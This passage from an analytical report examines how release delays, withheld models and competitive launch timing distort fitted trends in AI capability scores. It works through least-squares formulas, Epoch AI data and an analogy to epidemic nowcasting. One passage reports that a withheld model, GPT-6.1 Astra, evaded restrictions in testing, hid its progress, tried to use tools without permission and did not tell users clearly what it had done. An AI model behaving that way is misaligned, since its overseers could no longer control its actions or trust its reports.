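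One important limit of the comparison is that a company chooses the delay between internal use and release and can change it at once. The open-weight lag depends mainly on how quickly one group of developers can match another, which changes gradually with their computing power and methods. Even so, the open-weight record shows that a lag can drift by several months in little more than a year, and it gives no reason to expect internal delays to be steadier.

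### Pressure for longer delays in late 2026

Two developments in November 2026 suggest that release delays may now be growing. The first is an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources. According to these sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use.

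Some of the evidence for powerful unreleased models is public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

The report supports a large capability gap, but it gives no dates or index scores for calculating L or L′. The companies' replies are better evidence about the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back", but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

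On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely, and announced several steps Anthropic had taken on its own. These steps affect the trend in different ways.

Anthropic lengthened its release delay by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that this had pushed back some launches. The delay for each finished model grows by a day for every day Anthropic holds it. The combined public frontier can still rise during the pause if a rival releases a better model.

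Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Such limits can make the measured delay misleadingly short if an analyst starts counting from full internal access. Suppose staff start using a model on a small scale in September and get full access in November, and the company releases it in January. The delay is four months from first use but two from full access. Switching to the second starting point would halve the measured delay, even though the public got the model no sooner.

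In the most widely reported step, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to Amodei's passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a pause in the release of the latest model, but Amodei's passage applies them to training the next one. If training starts later, both the internal and public frontiers reach the next level later, so the release delay can stay the same.

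If all internal progress slipped by six weeks, the internal frontier would be about 1.6 ECI points lower, which is less than the margin of error on a single frontier model's score. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because other work continues. According to Rojas, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

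The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the training delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this commitment and calls it grossly inadequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei's proposal for legislation has a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

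The AI Futures Project's estimates for these waits assume that they continue throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. A waiting period keeps new models out of research for a while, which slows the internal frontier but needn't change the release date. On a public chart, both a waiting period and a growing release delay would look like slower progress. An outsider who saw the public slope fall in 2027 couldn't tell from the scores whether Anthropic was building better models more slowly or holding them longer before release.

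A longer release delay can make a public chart understate how fast the companies' internal models are improving. Suppose the pace of internal progress doubles while holds on new models lengthen the delay by three months over a year. Only nine months of internal progress would then reach the public in twelve months, so once the faster models are released, the slope on a public chart would be 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times its earlier value. That is well short of the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. If the leading companies instead kept all their new frontier models for internal use, as some of the people in Mills's report were discussing, the public slope would soon fall to zero.

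## How uneven release dates distort a fitted trend line

The formulas so far describe smooth curves, but a real capability trend is a straight line fitted through a dozen or so models, each with its own release date and delay. Analysts usually fit it by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Uneven delays shift points sideways by different amounts, which can tilt the line.

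### The least-squares slope

Suppose the internal trend is straight and rises b points a year. Call a model's release date r and its release delay L. Its developer first used it at r − L, so:

score = a + b(r − L)

The least-squares slope is the covariance of score and date divided by the variance of the dates. The variance, Var(r), is the average squared distance of the release dates from their mean, so it is large when the dates are widely spread. The covariance of delay and date, Cov(L, r), is positive if later releases tended to have longer delays and negative if they had shorter ones. Putting the score into the definition gives:

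fitted slope = Cov(score, r) / Var(r) = b × (1 − Cov(L, r) / Var(r))

If every delay is the same, the covariance is zero and the fitted slope is b. If the delay grows or shrinks steadily, the fraction equals L′, the rate of change in the earlier formula. The new formula also covers delays that follow no pattern.

Take four models that a developer first used in months 0, 4, 8 and 12, each scoring 5 points more than the last. The true slope is 15 points a year, and the average delay is four months in every row:

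| Delays, in order (months) | Months of release | Fitted slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 15 |
| 6, 4, 4, 2 | 6, 8, 12, 14 | 21 |
| 2, 4, 4, 6 | 2, 8, 12, 18 | 11.5 |

The second and third rows contain the same four delays in a different order. With so few points, the first and last models largely determine the slope.

### Why random delays flatten the line

Delays that vary randomly around a constant average don't cancel out, because each model's release date includes its own delay. A longer delay makes the release date later, so delays and release dates are positively correlated even when delays are unrelated to when developers finish their models.

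If s is the date of first internal use and delays are independent of it, then Cov(L, r) = Var(L) and Var(r) = Var(s) + Var(L). The average fitted slope is therefore close to:

b × Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(L))

The fraction is always less than 1. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution, and it appears whenever the horizontal positions of the points contain random errors. Dates spread evenly over a window of W months have a variance of W²/12. If delays have a standard deviation of two months, their variance is 4, and a true slope of 15 points a year becomes:

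| Window | Var(s) | Fitted slope | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 108 | 14.5 | 4% |
| 24 months | 48 | 13.8 | 8% |
| 12 months | 12 | 11.3 | 25% |
| 6 months | 3 | 6.4 | 57% |

The flattening shrinks as the window gets longer, because the variance of the dates grows with the square of the window's length. Collecting more models from the same window doesn't remove it.

The 13 record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's list came out over 21 months, and their release dates have a variance of 37.5 square months. If their release delays had a standard deviation of two months, the fitted slope would be about 11% too low, so the published 14 points a year would correspond to an internal slope of 15.7. This probably overestimates the error, because the list includes only models that set a record on release. A model delayed until after a better one comes out is left off. New records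 came about seven and a half weeks apart on average, close enough for delays that vary this much to keep some models off the list. Those models would mainly be the ones with the longest delays, which flatten the line most.

### False breakpoints

A test for acceleration splits the data at a breakpoint, so each slope is fitted to a shorter period than the full trend. The period after the breakpoint is often the shorter of the two, because people tend to test for acceleration soon after they suspect it.

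Suppose internal progress is a steady 15 points a year and companies cut their release delay by three months over a six-month period. The public then sees nine months of internal progress in six, so the fitted slope for that period is 15 × 9/6 = 22.5 points a year. The slope ratio is 1.5 relative to the earlier slope of 15, even though the rate of internal progress has not changed. A single line fitted to two years of evenly spaced releases, ending with those six months, would have a slope of only 16.2.

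Letting a computer search for the breakpoint doesn't remove this distortion. The public data do bend when the release delay starts to shrink, so a good search will find that bend.

A small change in the delay before release can noticeably change a fitted slope. The five record-setting models from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 have a fitted slope of 16.7 points a year, 18% above the slope for all 13 reasoning models. If the delay shortened by about one month over those six months, that would account for the difference, though errors in the individual scores could too.

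With only two models, the choice of date can determine the estimated pace of progress. In spring 2026, the writer Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, or three times the normal pace. Todd added in a footnote that the pace would be twice normal if full release took another month. The public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, in June, four months after Claude Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview, the pace was only 1.5 times normal. Todd warned against reading much into a single data point and suggested that an unusually large training run might explain the jump.

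The slope before a breakpoint can be just as fragile. Epoch AI's slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models comes from ten record-setters, and the first, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, more than 11 months before the second. Without GPT-4, the slope rises to 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope would fall from 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4 still belongs in the fit, because the long wait for a better public model is part of the record. But how well the fitted slope reflects progress across all models, including unreleased ones, depends heavily on whether companies had a better model during those 11 months and didn't release it.

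Epoch AI's first breakpoint analysis went further back, to December 2021. It fitted two joined lines to 17 record-setting models, tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Epoch AI then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models, which gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. Resampling reflects the scatter of individual models, including scatter from uneven delays, but it can't reveal a drift in the delay that affects all models, because every resample contains the same drift.

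A break in the trend line can also reflect which company holds the record. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration of the frontier was mainly an acceleration of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. When the record passes to another company, the release delay for the newest points can change even if neither company has changed its release practice.

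### Why more frequent releases can look like faster progress

A chart of the best public model on each day stays flat until a release sets a new record, then jumps. The public frontier is therefore most out of date just before a jump.

Suppose internal models improve by 15 points a year, and a company releases its newest model every six months with no delay. The best public model matches the best internal one on release day and is 7.5 points behind just before the next release, so the average gap is 3.75 points. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average gap drops to about 0.6 points. The average public score in the first year of monthly releases is then 18.1 points higher than in the last year of half-yearly ones, and 3.1 of those points come only from the new schedule. The gain returns to 15 points the following year.

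Frequent releases also give a company more chances to get a score that is too high by luck. If it releases four equally capable models and the errors in their scores are independent, a chart that shows only record scores will include the highest of the four, which will on average be about one standard deviation too high. For recent ECI scores, that is nearly 2 points.

A third effect is that periods with more releases have more influence on the fit. Least squares normally gives every model the same weight, so a half-year with six records counts six times as much as one with a single record. This makes no difference if the trend is perfectly straight, but if it is curved, the extra weight pulls the fitted slope towards the rate of progress in the busy period.

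### How Epoch AI tested for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of four capability measures dealt with some of these problems by preparing each dataset in four ways:

- **Records on release:** only models that scored higher than every earlier release.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- **Daily maximum:** the staircase, with one value for each day.
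- **Daily interpolated:** straight lines between one record and the next, again with one value for each day.

Epoch AI included the interpolated version because more frequent releases otherwise "mechanically" look like faster progress. In the example above, interpolation recovers the correct 15 points a year under both schedules because every release lies on the internal trend. It can't fill in the period after the latest record, because that requires the next record.

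The study then fitted eight curves to each version. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Two others allowed the slope to change, one between non-reasoning and reasoning models and the other at a breakpoint the software chose. The remaining five bent gradually upwards, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly compared the errors over the following six months. It also removed observations to check whether the choice of best curve depended on individual models.

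Acceleration held across all four versions of the data on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the study could not determine the exact growth rate. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

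These checks make it unlikely that release frequency alone produced the acceleration. They are weaker evidence about release delays, because all four versions date models by release. If delays shortened steadily, the models used to test the predictions would also have shorter delays, so a curve distorted by those delays would still predict them well.

The size of the acceleration is the better argument that shorter release delays alone didn't cause it, as it was for METR's doubling time. To double the public slope between September 2024 and April 2026 with no change in internal progress, companies would have had to cut their release delays by 19 months. Smaller accelerations are harder to defend because smaller cuts could produce them. Lorica reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

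### Dating models by first internal use

If the internal trend is straight, plotting each model at the date its developer first used it puts every point back on the internal line. This removes the shift, the flattening and any tilt caused by a changing delay.

However, outsiders can plot a model only after its release. Of the models that companies first used two years ago, nearly all that will ever be released are already public, but a model first used two months ago is public only if its company released it within two months. The newest part of the re-dated chart therefore contains only models that companies released quickly.

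Companies may hold their strongest models longest, because those need the most safety testing, and this would flatten the recent end of a trend line. If stronger models were released as quickly as weaker ones, the missing models would leave gaps without tilting the line. Suppose a developer's internal frontier rises by 15 points a year. It releases each flagship model after eight months, and a smaller version that scores 5 points less after two. On a chart that dates models by when the company first used them, the latest flagship is eight months old and the latest small model is two months old. Internal progress over the six months between them was 7.5 points, but the small model scores only 2.5 points more than the flagship. The most recent slope on the chart is therefore 5 points a year, a third of the true rate. Once the missing flagships are released, this apparent slowdown disappears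 and a new one appears at later dates.

Re-dating only some models can also distort the slope. If an analyst dates Claude Fable 5 to 24 February 2026, when Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, and leaves the other dates in Epoch AI's list unchanged, Fable 5 comes before GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Both scored lower, so they no longer count as records, and the fitted slope rises from 14.2 to 14.6 points a year. This small increase comes from dating Anthropic's model by internal use and its rivals' models by release, even though OpenAI also used GPT-5.5 internally before releasing it.

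Even a chart by release date can be missing the newest models, because METR may not measure a model until some time after it comes out.

### The same problem in epidemic data

Epidemiologists have studied this bias for years. A health agency can count infections by the date it receives a report, which resembles a release date, or by the date symptoms began, which resembles first internal use. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* describes the trade-off. Analysts who use report dates must remove a long and uncertain delay. Symptom dates avoid this delay, but recent counts are too low because some people who are already ill are not yet in the data.

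The absence of these cases is called right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that events with long delays are missing from the most recent data, so short delays are over-represented and the average delay looks too short. In early COVID-19 data, the mean time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 with one. According to the paper, the error can reach 50% in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays. A table of release delays that covers only released AI models is biased in the same way.

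*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared growth rates from raw case counts with rates from counts corrected by nowcasting, which estimates how many recent events have happened but are not yet in the data. The two rates agreed for older dates, but the raw rate was substantially lower for the last few weeks, so the raw curve made the outbreak appear to be shrinking faster than it was. Dating cases by when they were reported avoided the missing data, but it put the peak at the start of July, whereas dating them by the patient's test put it at the end of June.

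The usual correction scales up recent counts. If four cases have arrived for a given day, and 40% of cases normally arrive that quickly, the estimated total is ten. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind, which assumes that the pattern of delays stays constant. The pattern can change, as it did during the mpox outbreak, when laboratories added a day of processing on 30 June 2022. Overton and colleagues learned of this from the people handling the data and adjusted the older records to match, which made their estimates more accurate. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring changes in the reporting delay could severely bias the results.

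AI analysts can't copy the correction directly. The English team had almost 3,500 cases to learn the pattern of delays from, while first-use dates are public for only a handful of AI models. Scaling up a count would also estimate only how many models are missing, but a capability trend needs their scores. Analysts could use a cruder method and cut off the incomplete recent period, as Johnson and colleagues note many health agencies do. An analyst who thinks companies hold models for up to eight months could date models by first use and ignore every first use in the last eight months. The resulting slope would be more reliable but couldn't show a recent acceleration.

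### Putting a range on the slope

Without first-use dates, an analyst can still work out how much plausible delays could change the slope. It takes two guesses. The first is the drift, D, which is how many months the typical delay grew between the first and last model on the chart. It is negative if the delay shrank. The second is the scatter, σ, the standard deviation of individual delays around that typical value. If W is the time from the first release to the last, the least-squares formula becomes:

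internal slope ≈ fitted slope / [(1 − D/W) × (1 − σ²/Var(r))]

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the line by release date, and note W and Var(r).
2. Choose the largest plausible fall and rise in the typical delay.
3. Choose a plausible range for the scatter, starting at zero.
4. Calculate the internal slope for each combination and report the lowest and highest results.

For Epoch AI's 13 reasoning models, the fitted slope is 14 points a year, W is 21 months and Var(r) is 37.5. If the typical delay changed by at most two months in either direction and the scatter was at most two months, the results are:

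| Change in typical delay | Scatter | Internal slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 2 months | None | 12.8 |
| None | None | 14.0 |
| None | 2 months | 15.7 |
| Rose by 2 months | 2 months | 17.3 |

The range is about 13 to 17. The top is probably too high, because the record filter removes some of the flattening.

Adjusting release dates by random delays makes the error worse. This method subtracts a random plausible delay from each date, refits the line many times and reports the spread of slopes. The random delays are unrelated to the true ones, so they scatter the dates more and flatten the line further.

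For a slope ratio, the analyst applies the correction separately on each side of the breakpoint. Epoch AI's first analysis had about 28 months of data before April 2024 and 20 months after. If the typical delay grew by two months in the first period and shrank by two in the second, the slope ratio falls from 1.85 to about 1.6. If the delay shrank by two months and then grew by two, the ratio rises to 2.2. This range is in addition to the statistical interval of 1.3 to 3.1, which does not account for changes in the delay.

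## Releases timed to competitors and models held back

AI companies consider their rivals when deciding when to release models. The public trend closely follows the internal one if companies release everything as soon as they can, but if the leading company releases only part of what it has, the public trend may instead measure how fast its nearest competitor is improving.

### Releasing only enough to stay ahead

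Because competitors learn from what a company releases, it has reason to show as little as possible. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a repeating cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others reverse-engineer the advance and close the gap. To slow this cycle, a leader could keep its strongest models internal and release only a model slightly better than the runner-up's best.

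Suppose two companies both start at 150. The leader's internal models improve by 30 points a year, while the runner-up improves by 15 and releases everything immediately. Ignoring the leader's small winning margin, the scores are:

| Year | Leader's internal frontier | Public frontier | Hidden lead | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 180 | 165 | 15 | 6 months |
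| 2 | 210 | 180 | 30 | 12 months |
| 3 | 240 | 195 | 45 | 18 months |

The leader sets every public record, but the public trend rises at the runner-up's pace. In the formula for a changing delay, L′ is 1 − 15/30 = 0.5, so the public slope is 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15 points a year. If the leader doubled its pace to 60 points a year, the public slope would still be 15. If the runner-up sped up from 15 to 25, the public slope would also rise to 25, and an outsider would wrongly conclude that the frontier had accelerated.

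Small gaps between public models are weak evidence of this strategy, because evenly matched companies would produce them too. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 2 points, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by about 2.

Release delays are a better test of this rule. If the leader had followed it since GPT-4 while improving twice as fast as the runner-up, the delay would have grown from seven months in March 2023 to more than two years by June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay for Fable 5 at only 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. That is strong evidence against the rule, at least in this extreme form, but it isn't conclusive. A company could train a small model that only matches what its best internal model scored a year earlier, and release it soon afterward. The small model's delay would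 be short even though the public had waited a year for that level of capability.

For part of 2026, the public trend line followed OpenAI's releases while Anthropic held back a stronger model, citing safety. If Mythos Preview scored about the same as Fable 5, Anthropic was 6.3 points ahead of the best public model when its staff first used Mythos on 24 February. OpenAI then set the next two public records, which accounted for almost all the public progress over those months. Fable 5 raised the record by only 0.8 points when it came out in June. OpenAI may also have had stronger unreleased models, so this doesn't show which company was ahead.

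### Releasing before the lead disappears

A company may instead release each model as soon as it can, because a model earns most while it is the best available. Suppose a rival will match a new model in eight weeks. The developer will have a five-week lead if it releases the model after three weeks of testing, but no lead if it waits two months.

This strategy keeps delays short, which limits how much they can change. If delays stay between zero and two months, a gradual shift from one end of that range to the other over three years changes the slope by only about 6%.

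Developers feel pressure to release quickly only when they can see a competitor. According to a report that Stix and colleagues cite, an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and Anthropic did not release its first Claude model until March 2023.

Some leads have since been short. Gemini 3 Pro held the ECI record for 23 days. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on another index within five hours of its release, according to *模型发布当天就过时*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. But neither Google's nor Meta's model moved the public frontier, because two Anthropic models already scored higher.

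OpenAI held the ECI record for longer, from December 2025 to June 2026, and beat its own record three times. A company that wanted to reveal as little as possible would have had no reason to do that unless it expected a rival to catch up.

### How a rival's launch creates bursts and lulls

Suppose a company plans to release models in months 4, 8 and 12, each 5 points better than the last. A competitor's launch prompts it to release the second model in month 6 instead. The public score rises at 30 points a year from month 4 to month 6 and at 10 points a year from month 6 to month 12, while internal progress stays at 15 points a year.

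The lull comes because the company has already released the model it would have launched in month 8. If it also releases every later model two months earlier, there is no lull, because the release delay has permanently fallen from four months to two.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward, writing "we will pull up some releases", as The Hill reported. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, within days, though it must already have been preparing the launch. In a question-and-answer session just afterwards, OpenAI said the full o3 was still due only "in the coming months", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*, and it arrived in April. If R1 sped up the release of OpenAI's strongest model, it didn't do so by much.

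Altman gave a more lasting reason for shorter delays in the same session. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* quotes his prediction that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", and a company with a smaller lead has less capability to hold back.

A better-documented case came that December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and delaying work on advertising and AI agents. Sun (2025) cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for later in December but moved it forward to the 9th. OpenAI released the model on the 11th.

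Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, disputed that account, saying that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI had a working model before Altman sent the memo, though the memo could still have changed the launch date.

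Even if The Verge was right, OpenAI moved the launch by at most 20 days, from 31 December to 11 December. Over short intervals, that is enough to make progress look very different:

| Interval between ECI records | Slope with the actual date | Slope with a 31 December launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | 32 points a year | 17 points a year |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex | 7 points a year | 11 points a year |

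The same shift changes the fitted slope by only about 0.1 points a year over the 21 months covered by Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models.

### How often companies release models

Releases have become much more frequent. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven companies released between March 2023 and mid-July 2026:

| Year | Releases | Average gap, all seven companies | Average gap, OpenAI | Average gap, Anthropic |
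|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 103 days | 116 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 52 days | 55 days |
| 2026, to mid-July | 23 | 8 days | 35 days | 29 days |

The gap between releases across the industry shrank partly because more companies began releasing models. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this effect, but Segreto notes that they fell partly because companies stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to release smaller updates. A company can make that switch only once. The count also misses some models. It includes no Meta models after April 2025, although 钛媒体 reports that Meta launched its Muse Spark series in April 2026.

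Cloutier and colleagues found a similar change with a different selection of models. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 213 days on average before reasoning models, every 120 days in the period that followed, and every 51 days in the current period of AI agents.

These figures show how often companies release models, but not how long they hold them before release. They also don't measure progress at the frontier, because most releases don't set a record. Epoch AI lists only four new records from the first half of 2026, about one for every six releases in Segreto's count.

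A new model comes out somewhere in the industry every eight days, so almost any launch falls within a few days of another, and closeness to a rival's launch is weak evidence of deliberate timing. For instance, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came out one week after Anthropic's latest model, but that timing could easily be chance.

Same-day launches by the same two companies are stronger evidence of deliberate timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026). On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. At its average pace in early 2026, OpenAI would have launched about eight models by the end of September, each with roughly a 1 in 21 chance of sharing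 a working day with an Anthropic launch. We would therefore expect about 0.4 shared days by chance, but there were two.

Two coincidences can't prove coordination, particularly since journalists notice same-day launches and ignore the rest. But if one company did respond to the other, it must have had a finished model waiting, because training one takes longer than an afternoon. A wait of a few days would explain the timing, so these launches provide little evidence about long delays.

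The September launches also raise the possibility that companies will start to compete less over their strongest models. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) describes the new models as cheaper versions of flagships, not major steps up in capability, and reports that businesses are moving towards cheaper models. If most revenue comes from cheaper models, a company loses less by keeping its strongest model internal. Competition could then produce more releases while the best public models fell further behind the best internal ones.

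### Models that the public never gets

Some models never reach the public. On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed internal safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026).

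Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was much better at many complex reasoning tasks but fell short on staying within its authority and telling users clearly what it had done. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), a Chinese report on the decision, adds that when the model met restrictions in tests, it tended to evade them, hide its progress and try to use tools without permission.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol instead. 梁 describes Sol as slightly less capable overall than the withheld model, but almost as good at coding and using computers, at a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI had a cheaper model to sell, so competition didn't force it to release its strongest one. The gap in the public record was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November.

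A company may keep a safe model internal because it is expensive to run or because rivals could copy it. Both are also reasons to use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model is cheaper to run, and a rival that copies it learns less than it would from the original. According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战，“是兄弟就砍一刀*, OpenAI used distillation to put the abilities of GPT-6 Astra into the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Astra was also public, but if a company releases only the distilled model, the original never appears in charts of public models.

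A switch to releasing distilled models instead of the originals can look like a slowdown. If each distilled model scores 5 points lower than its original and internal progress is 15 points a year, the public frontier stalls for four months after the switch and then rises at its old slope.

### Why withholding the best models flattens the line

Withholding models at random distorts a trend only slightly. Most models don't set records, so a randomly chosen one would probably not have been on the chart anyway.

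Even random withholding of potential record-setters leaves the slope intact. Suppose each new model scores s points more than the last, and the company withholds each one permanently with probability q. The best public model is then, on average, q/(1 − q) models behind the newest internal one:

average capability gap = s × q / (1 − q)

With a new model every two months and progress of 15 points a year, s is 2.5:

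| Share of models withheld | Average capability gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 22.5 points |

If the company always withholds half its models, the gap between its internal and public models averages 2.5 points at every date, and the public slope is still 15 points per year. But companies that worry about danger will withhold more models as capability rises. If the share withheld grows from 50% to 75% over two years, the gap widens by 5 points and the public slope falls to about 12.5. If the share then grows to 90% over the next two years, the slope falls to about 7.5. If a company withholds everything above a certain score, the public frontier stops there while internal models continue to improve.

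Limited releases have a similar effect when the most dangerous models are held back longest. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI company deciding how to release a model useful for both attacking and defending computer systems. The same AI help speeds up attackers more, because they only need to exploit a flaw, while defenders have to build and test a patch. Giving defenders early access was the company's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases. The paper recommends this over withholding such models entirely. Early access would make the distortion in public charts temporary. Google already restricts a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash to trusted governments, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers, 钛媒体 reports.

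Anthropic's November 2026 pause on general releases is also selective, as it applies only to new frontier models. Anthropic can still release cheaper models, so the number of releases may stay high while the public frontier stands still.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on 25 interviews, conducted in August and September 2025, with researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty interviewees clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected public release, and 30% gave more qualified answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

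The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting such systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. Both numbers are rough because only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part, the sample wasn't random, and an AI model sorted the transcripts into categories.

The most common reason participants gave for expecting internal use was that releasing a model would help competitors catch up, which came up in 12 transcripts. Limited computing power came up in ten, because chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. Security came up in six, including the risk that others would copy or misuse the model. One participant cited both cost and copying, and predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it internal and sell only distilled versions.

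In ten transcripts, participants cited financial pressure as a reason to expect less secrecy. A startup founder argued that people overrate the chance of secrecy because companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. In seven, participants said governments might stop companies from keeping such powerful systems to themselves. Others thought that some companies had a culture of openness, that outside customers would find valuable uses the developers lacked the expertise to find, or that leaks and parallel discoveries would make secrecy pointless.

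The financial argument explains why companies will keep releasing models, but not why they would release their best ones. A company can earn money from a cheaper model while holding back its strongest, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The argument about computing power becomes stronger as models improve. One former employee of a leading AI company estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. A company that believed this estimate would lose money by renting the same chips to customers for less than $1 million, and it would need a higher price as its model got better at research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) likewise argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI development itself, gives companies an advantage too valuable to give up.

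## Unreleased models that speed up the next generation

In the examples so far, the pace of internal progress was a given, and release dates affected only when the public saw the results. But a company can use an unreleased model in its own research, which may make the internal trend steeper.

### How one model helps to build the next

The loop has five steps:

1. A developer finishes a model, and its staff start to use it.
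2. They use it to write code, run and monitor experiments, generate training data, and teach smaller models by distillation.
3. Researchers test more ideas each month and find improvements sooner.
4. The developer builds those improvements into the next model, which arrives earlier or turns out better.
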